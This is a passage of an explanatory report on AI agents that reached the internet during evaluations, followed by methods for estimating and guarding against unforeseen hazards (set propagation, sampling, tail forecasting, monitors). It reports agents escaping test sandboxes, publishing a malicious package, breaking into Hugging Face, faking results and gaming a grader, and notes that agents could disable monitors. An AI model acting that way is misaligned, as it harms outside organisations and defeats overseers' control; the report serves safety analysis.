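| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 real systems that installed its malicious software package, including one at a security company | Convinced itself that it was in a simulation |
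| An internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

None of this needed an unknown flaw. The models used basic techniques against weakly protected systems.

The prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access, so the agent shared its designers' mistaken estimate of what it could reach. This made the models' safety training, which Anthropic had left in place, a weaker safeguard. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then decided that it wasn't. The internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into the differences between the models, since these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

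The earliest incident dates from April, and the evidence was in the transcripts all along. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations that day, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Spot checks would probably have missed the six runs involved, out of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had a 96% chance of containing none of the six, and a 95% chance of including at least one would have required a sample of about 55,000. Testing the connection before the evaluations started would have taken far less work. Anthropic says that such a test could have helped, as could monitoring the runs as they happened. It says it will expand its monitoring and examine its vendors more rigorously.

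### How many incidents there were

Counts of such incidents depend heavily on what people include. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, including escapes from test environments and faked results. An agent can fake a result without reaching anything its developers thought was out of reach, so not all 44 cases are incidents of this kind.

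California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, and that it had made 27 of those incidents public. IBTimes UK points out that the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks.

### Why it happened

California Attorney General Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

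The first lesson OpenAI drew, in July, was that security has to keep up with rapidly advancing capabilities. In its technical report, OpenAI described the old controls as based on its understanding of the threat at the time. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also thought the attack revealed something new about the models and called it "a major warning shot".

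Both sides have an interest in their account of the attack. A company looks less negligent if nobody could have expected it, and a prosecutor has to show that it was predictable.

A third explanation concerns incentives. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article, describes an analysis of the test's scoring by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. An agent that admitted defeat got the same failing mark as one caught cheating. Suppose that mark is 0, a pass is 1, and cheating succeeds with probability q. Cheating then has an expected score of q, which beats giving up however small q is. If being caught cost k points, cheating would pay only when

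q − (1 − q)k > 0, or q > k/(1 + k)

With k = 9, an agent would need a better than 90% chance of getting away with it. This assumes that the score influenced the agents' choices, and OpenAI did find them reasoning at length about how to pass the grader. OpenAI has moved towards a similar explanation. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and now attributes it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

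According to the argument about unguarded hazards, harm occurs only if the agent can reach the hazard, takes a route to it, and isn't stopped on the way. Rising capability explains how the agents could chain together unknown flaws and find a new way out within two days of the repair. It doesn't explain why an evaluation continued after the alert of 27 June. Bad supervision explains that and the missing monitors, but not why the agents tried to get out. The impossible tasks, the scoring, and the training that rewarded probing explain why they tried. These explanations differ more about who or what is to blame than about what happened.

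Until late May, internet access was a missed outcome at OpenAI, because agents could get online but OpenAI had planned as if they couldn't. After that, at least one team knew that agents had got online, and from 27 June the responders knew that the package service was being misused. From then on, OpenAI was leaving a known weakness unattended, even though the particular flaw that agents used on 8 July was new. The break-in at Hugging Face is a better example of a missed outcome, because even the staff who had seen the warnings don't seem to have expected agents to attack another company.

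Anthropic calls its case closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The mistake was about the environment rather than the models' abilities, and a much weaker agent could have used the same open connection. Even so, the estimate of what the models could reach was too small, and the safeguards were off because of it.

Most of the evidence about causes comes from the companies themselves. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the training data and the ability to run the models involved. They could then test causes more directly, for example by placing an older model in a copy of OpenAI's sandbox. If that model also found a way out, rising capability would explain less of what happened in July.

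## How can missed outcomes be found, or guarded against while still unknown?

A designer choosing which hazards to guard against needs an outer estimate, which includes every hazard that hasn't been ruled out. The strictest way to compute one requires the equations of the physical system and every weight of the neural network that controls it. Other methods require only the ability to run the system, or a set of past records, but they guarantee less. Some guards work even when the estimate is wrong.

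### Pushing sets of states through the system

A simulation follows one starting state at a time, so it can't show what happens from the states between the ones it tried. Set propagation follows all of them at once. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the standard procedure for a neural-network controller:

1. Take the set of all states in which the system might start.
2. Compute a set that contains every output the network could give for those states.
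3. Use the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the system could pass through before the next control step.
4. Take the states that are possible at the end of that step as the new starting set, and repeat.

If none of these sets contains the hazard, the system can't reach it from any of the starting states within the time covered. This is a proof, not a statistical result. But it applies only to one trained network, one set of equations and one time limit, and it gives no guarantee if the equations are wrong.

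The sets are usually too large because the computer has to describe them with simple shapes. The excess can grow at every step, which engineers call the wrapping effect. Suppose a tool uses boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and the system rotates its state by 45 degrees per step. After one step, a square with sides of 1 fits in a box with sides of 1.41. That box is then rotated, and the result fits in a box with sides of 2. After eight steps, the true set is the original square again, but the box has sides of 16 and an area 256 times as large.

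Tools also lose information about how quantities depend on each other. Suppose the current state is x, the controller's output u is always −x, and the next state is x + u, so the state is 0 after one step. If a tool records only that x and u each lie between −1 and 1, it computes a range of −2 to 2 for the next state. After ten steps the computed range is −1,024 to 1,024.

POLAR-Express reduces both errors by representing each quantity as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error. In the example, it can compute x₀ − x₀ = 0. Wang and colleagues compared it with a simple combination of two existing tools, one for networks and one for physical systems. The combination returned "unknown" on 28 of 30 tasks because its sets were too large, while POLAR-Express settled all 30. Wang and colleagues tuned all the tools themselves, so they may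 have tuned POLAR-Express better than the others.

The easiest tasks had two state variables and took less than a second. The hardest was a drone with 12 state variables and a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, which took POLAR-Express about nine minutes. No other tool produced a valid result for it. One ran for five hours without finishing the first step, and another computed sets that didn't contain the simulated flights, so they weren't outer estimates at all. (Simulation is a cheap check on any such tool, since one path outside the set refutes it.)

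Wang and colleagues say that current techniques still scale poorly to systems with many dimensions. A language-model agent working on a computer has no short list of state variables and no equations of motion, so these techniques can't determine which outcomes it can reach.

### How loose bounds cause false alarms

*Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) measured how much the choice of method matters. A constrained zonotope represents a convex polytope in a form that takes little computation to stretch, add and intersect. The networks studied use ReLU neurons, which output 0 for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. If a set of inputs includes both signs, the neuron changes only the negative part, so an exact calculation has to split the set in two, and twenty such splits can produce about a million pieces.

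Their approximate method covers the bend with a triangle, so there is always only one piece. They tested both methods on a system with two state variables over five steps, alongside earlier methods based on linear programming (LP) and semidefinite programming (SDP). The last column shows how much larger the final set is than the exact one, so 0.8 means 80% larger.

| Method | Seconds | Excess size |
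|---|---|---|
| Exact zonotopes | 1.2 | 0 |
| Approximate zonotopes | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| LP | 0.03 | 330 |
| LP, starting set divided up | 0.89 | 19 |
| SDP | 56 | 207 |
| SDP, starting set divided up | 2,049 | 11 |

Zhang and Xu also placed an unsafe region near the system's path. They could prove that the system avoids it with either zonotope method, but not with the other methods. A designer using one of the other methods would have kept an unreachable hazard on the list. But the LP method is ten times faster than approximate zonotopes, so it makes sense to try it first and use a tighter method on the hazards it can't rule out.

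### Looking for violations from the inside

When an outer estimate includes a hazard, the designer can't tell whether the system can reach it or whether the estimate is too large. *UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "unknown dilemma" and addresses it with an inner estimate. The method follows a set of inputs through a ReLU network. Where a neuron would split the set in two, the method picks one side at random and keeps a polytope that lies wholly inside that side. Every point in the final polytope is therefore a real output of the network. If any of those points are forbidden, the network violates the requirement. Otherwise the method starts again with new random choices.

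Liang and colleagues tested the inner method on networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Exact solvers show that the requirement was false in 43 of the 44 tasks, and the inner method found 39 of those 43 violations with a limit of one minute per run. Three methods based on outer estimates settled none of the 44 tasks, but this comparison favors the inner method because an outer estimate alone can never prove a requirement false.

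The inner search's speed is useful even to someone who wants certainty. An exact solver took about 52,500 seconds for all 44 tasks. When Liang and colleagues ran the inner search first and gave the solver only the tasks that search had not resolved, the total fell to about 10,900 seconds.

If the search finds no violation, the method reports that the requirement holds, with a confidence level. The confidence level is the share of randomly sampled outputs that lie within the convex hull of the pieces found so far. It measures how much of the output region the search has covered, not the probability that the requirement holds. It was around 40% for one requirement that the exact solvers had found to be false. Liang and colleagues call the figure a preliminary reference and recommend the method mainly for finding violations.

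### Sampling with a safety margin

Many systems are too complicated for set propagation but easy to run. In *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, Lew and Pavone (2020) draw random inputs, run the system on each, and take the convex hull of the outcomes. As the number of samples grows, this hull approaches the convex hull of the true reachable set, but any finite number of samples can miss outcomes near the edge.

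Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, add a margin. Their algorithm, ε-RandUP, enlarges the hull by a distance ε in every direction. They prove that the enlarged hull probably contains every reachable outcome if three conditions hold:

- There is a known number L such that inputs a distance d apart never lead to outcomes more than L × d apart.
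- Around every point on the edge of the input set, each sample has a probability of at least Λ of landing within ε/(2L).
- Every outcome on the edge of the reachable set comes from an input on the edge of the input set.

With M samples, the probability that the enlarged hull leaves something out is then at most

N × (1 − Λ)^M

where N is the number of balls of radius ε/(2L) needed to cover the edge of the input set. The reasoning is short. One ball contains no sample with probability at most (1 − Λ)^M, so the chance that any of the N balls is empty is at most N times that. If none is empty, every input on the edge is within ε/L of a sample, and its outcome is within L × ε/L = ε of a sampled outcome, which the margin covers.

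Suppose the starting states form a square with sides of 0.5, ε = 0.02 and L = 1. The square's edge has length 2, so 100 balls of radius 0.01 cover it. A random point on the edge has a probability of at least about 0.01 of landing within 0.01 of any given edge point. With 1,400 samples, the chance of failure is at most 100 × 0.99^1400, or about 1 in 13,000. If L is 10, the balls must be ten times smaller, and a similar guarantee takes about 16,000 samples. Adding dimensions increases the number of samples needed much faster than raising L does.

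In Lew and colleagues' tests on a small neural-network controller, ε-RandUP was faster and more accurate than the LP method, whose overestimate grew with the number of steps. They also used ε-RandUP to steer a free-floating robot of uncertain mass around obstacles, recomputing the plan ten times a second from 1,000 samples. A controller that ignored the uncertainty hit an obstacle.

The conditions can fail without visible signs. Suppose the outcome is x² and inputs run from −1 to 1. Both edge inputs give 1, so a tester who samples only the edge will never see an outcome near 0. Sampling the whole input set fixes this but takes more samples. A wrong L is harder to notice. If a door opens for one code in a million, neighbouring codes can lead to very different outcomes, and no useful L exists. The door will probably stay shut in every sample, and a margin of 0.02 around those outcomes won't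 include the open door. The method therefore suits smooth physical motion much better than software, where the routes that designers miss often depend on a single exact input.

### Forecasting from the tail

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to estimate how likely a failure is in a large deployment, even if the failure never occurred in the test. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering it on another attempt. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p, and measure it by sampling many answers to the same query or by calculating the probability of a specific harmful answer.

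Among n queries, most of the risk often comes from the few with the highest p. Let p(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that the highest scores follow a straight line, as extreme-value theory predicts for many distributions:

ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

Here a is negative and ψ(n) is the score that corresponds to p(n). They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. Solving for p(n) gives

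−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k), with k = −1/a and C = e^(−kb)

Suppose the tests indicate that p(100) is one in a million and p(1,000) is one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these have exponents of −6 and −4, so the exponent shrinks by a third each time n grows tenfold. The formula then gives about 0.2% for p(10,000) and 1.7% for p(100,000). Someone who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 test queries would most likely have seen no failure, yet the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 would produce the failure about once in 60 attempts.

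To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but is only a proxy for whether the model gives useful help.

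Another of their tests is closer to the problem of missed outcomes. They forecast how many queries would produce a telltale keyword with a probability above some threshold, but only when such queries were too rare to expect one in the test set. The forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the highest ones, was off by a factor of at least 2,000, because typical queries are a poor guide to extreme ones.

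The forecast for the worst query was too low 34% of the time, so a designer should treat it as a best guess, not an upper bound. It also assumes that the deployed model receives the same kinds of queries as in the test. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt to the model break this assumption, and users who discover new applications may break it too. If one query in 100,000 triggers the behaviour by a different mechanism, the ten highest scores among 1,000 tests may not reflect that mechanism at all. The rule of three doesn't depend on the shape of the tail, but it can't give a useful bound for a deployment much larger than the test.

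Adversarial search, which looks directly for the worst inputs, makes different mistakes. According to Jones and colleagues, it can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and it can miss common ones if it searches the wrong kinds of input. A designer can use both methods, because either one can reveal a hazard the designer had missed.

### Two answers for an unseen step

For the robot whose log contains no step from B to C, a paired estimate fills the gap with two opposite assumptions instead of a single guess. The chance of reaching D from A is 0 if the unseen step always fails and 0.81, as before, if it always succeeds.

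The calculation solves the same Bellman equations two times, so it costs about twice as much as solving them once. MOReL's altered model, which sends unknown steps to a dead end, already supplies the lower figure. For the upper one, the designer sends each unknown step to whichever possible next state gives the highest chance of reaching the hazard. With a threshold δ, the two figures lead to one of three labels:

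| Lower figure | Upper figure | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Above δ | Above δ | Reachable |
| At or below δ | Above δ | Unknown |
| At or below δ | At or below δ | Unreachable |

D is labeled "unknown". A pessimistic learner trained on the same log would label it "unreachable", and a designer couldn't tell that label from one based on thousands of trials.

The designer can also use the gap between the figures to choose which test to run. Here the gap comes entirely from the step from B to C, which the robot can attempt with the way from C to D blocked, without risking an entry into D. If the step's true success rate is 90%, two attempts have a 99% chance of including a success, which would make D "reachable". Showing that D is unreachable takes far more attempts. After 300 failures and no successes, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 1% on the step's success rate, so the upper figure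 for D is 0.81 × 0.01 = 0.0081. Getting that figure below 1 in 10,000 would take about 24,000 failures.

The upper figure depends on what the designers already know. In this example, they know from the map that advancing from B leads to C or nowhere. If the step could also lead straight to D, the upper figure would be 0.9. In a large environment with thousands of unseen steps and no map, the upper figure for almost every hazard would be close to 1.

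### Guards that don't depend on the estimate

Designers can reduce the damage from missed outcomes by choosing guards that would still work if the estimate were wrong.

Monitoring an outcome directly can catch an agent that reaches it by an unknown route. A sensor inside D detects a robot even if it arrives by lift or somebody carries it in, while a sensor in the corridor from C to D detects only robots that use the corridor. On a computer network, a monitor on the outgoing connection can detect unexpected traffic whatever technique the agent used, including a new one that a monitor for known attack techniques would miss.

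Such a monitor may report the harm too late. If the harm can't be undone, designers should put the guard shortly before it, at a point every route has to cross, such as the only door to a room. The claim that every route crosses this point is also an estimate, but it is much easier to check than a list of all routes to that point.

Designers can **deny access by default**, so that the agent may use only what they have approved. If they forget an item, the agent loses an option but doesn't gain a route to a hazard. Before approving a service, they have to consider everything it can do, including things it wasn't built for. OpenAI's agents got online through a package service they were allowed to use, so an approved list that only named the service would not have stopped them.

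**Designers can set an alarm to sound at every visit to a state marked "unreachable".** If the label is right, only a sensor fault can set off the alarm, so any genuine alarm proves that an outcome was missed. In the earlier example, staff noticed one in 50 entries into D, so the error would take 50 entries on average to come to light. A sensor that catches 95% of entries would expose it after about one. The designers should then recheck every other hazard they dismissed for the same reason, because one gap in a log can hide several hazards.

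Designers can record the assumptions behind each "unreachable" label and change the label to "unknown" when any of them changes, for instance when the agent receives more training, a new tool or a larger computing budget. Under this rule, the engineers who reused Ariane 4 software on Ariane 5 would have had to justify again why three variables were left unprotected. Designers can recheck a small controller after every training run, since POLAR-Express takes between a fraction of a second and a few minutes. For language models, Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and updating the forecast as real queries arrive.

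Each of these guards depends partly on what the agent can reach. An agent that can switch off the sensor in D, or edit the approved list, can get past the guard without triggering it. The designers therefore still have to show that the agent can't tamper with the guards. This claim covers only a few components, which they chose themselves, and they can test it by having a red team try to tamper with them.

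### What if the outer estimate flags nearly everything?

Engineers who have used outer estimates may object that they are too conservative to be useful. The LP method's set was more than 300 times too large, and a paired estimate without a good map labels almost everything "unknown". If each hazard flagged this way needs a constraint, the agent will hardly be able to do anything.

This problem is serious for constraints, which take options away from the agent, but less so for monitors, which don't. Suppose a company lists 200 hazards. It knows that 10 are reachable, has proved that 50 are not, and doesn't know about the other 140, three of which are in fact reachable. Each reachable hazard has a 2% chance per year of causing a loss of 1,000,000. A constraint costs 5,000 a year, mostly in lost performance, and prevents 99% of the loss. A monitor costs 100 a year and lets staff prevent half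 of it.

For each of the 10 hazards known to be reachable, a constraint is the better choice. It brings the yearly total to 5,200, compared with 10,100 for a monitor. For the 140 unknown hazards together, the result is different:

| Response | Cost of guards | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| A monitor for each | 14,000 | 30,000 | 44,000 |
| A constraint for each | 700,000 | 600 | 700,600 |

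The c/L rule gives the same answer when applied to each guard's extra cost and benefit. A monitor is worth having when the yearly probability is above 100/500,000, or 0.02%. Replacing it with a constraint costs another 4,900 and prevents another 49% of the loss, so it is worthwhile only above 4,900/490,000, or 1%. An unknown hazard has an average probability of about 0.04%, which justifies a monitor but not a constraint. A hazard known to be reachable has a probability of 2%, which justifies a constraint. The company doesn't need to know that three of the 140 are reachable, because the monitors pay for themselves if at least two are.

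The weak point in this plan is the staff who answer the alarms. Suppose each monitor costs 100, of which 80 goes to answering four false alarms a year. The 140 monitors then produce 560 false alarms a year, or about 11 a week, while a real event happens about once in 17 years. People who have answered thousands of false alarms may not react properly to a real one. If they prevent less than 23% of the loss, rather than the assumed half, the monitors cost more than they save.

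Monitoring outcomes that many hazards share helps with this. Most of the 140 might require the agent to make an outgoing connection, obtain a new password or enter a locked area. If ten monitors at such points can cover all 140, with the same cost and alarm rate per monitor as before, the company pays 1,000 and answers 40 false alarms a year. The total falls from 44,000 to 31,000. Even if each shared monitor costs ten times as much as a single one, the total is 40,000. With only 40 alarms, the company could also adopt a strict response, such as OpenAI's new rule of pausing an activity unless staff can dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. Checking the alarms would then take at most 20 hours a year instead of 280.

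Shared monitors can also catch hazards that nobody listed. For example, a monitor on outgoing connections reports an unexpected connection even if nobody had imagined what the agent would do with it. An outer estimate can't catch such hazards, because designers can only use it to check whether the agent might reach outcomes they have thought of.

If a monitor would be too late to prevent any of the loss, the company must choose between a constraint and nothing. For a loss of 1 million, a constraint is worth its cost only if the hazard's yearly probability is above about 0.5%, so the company would leave the unknown hazards unconstrained. For a loss of 100 million, the threshold falls to 0.005%. An average unknown hazard is well above that, so the company should constrain it without waiting to find out whether the agent can reach it.
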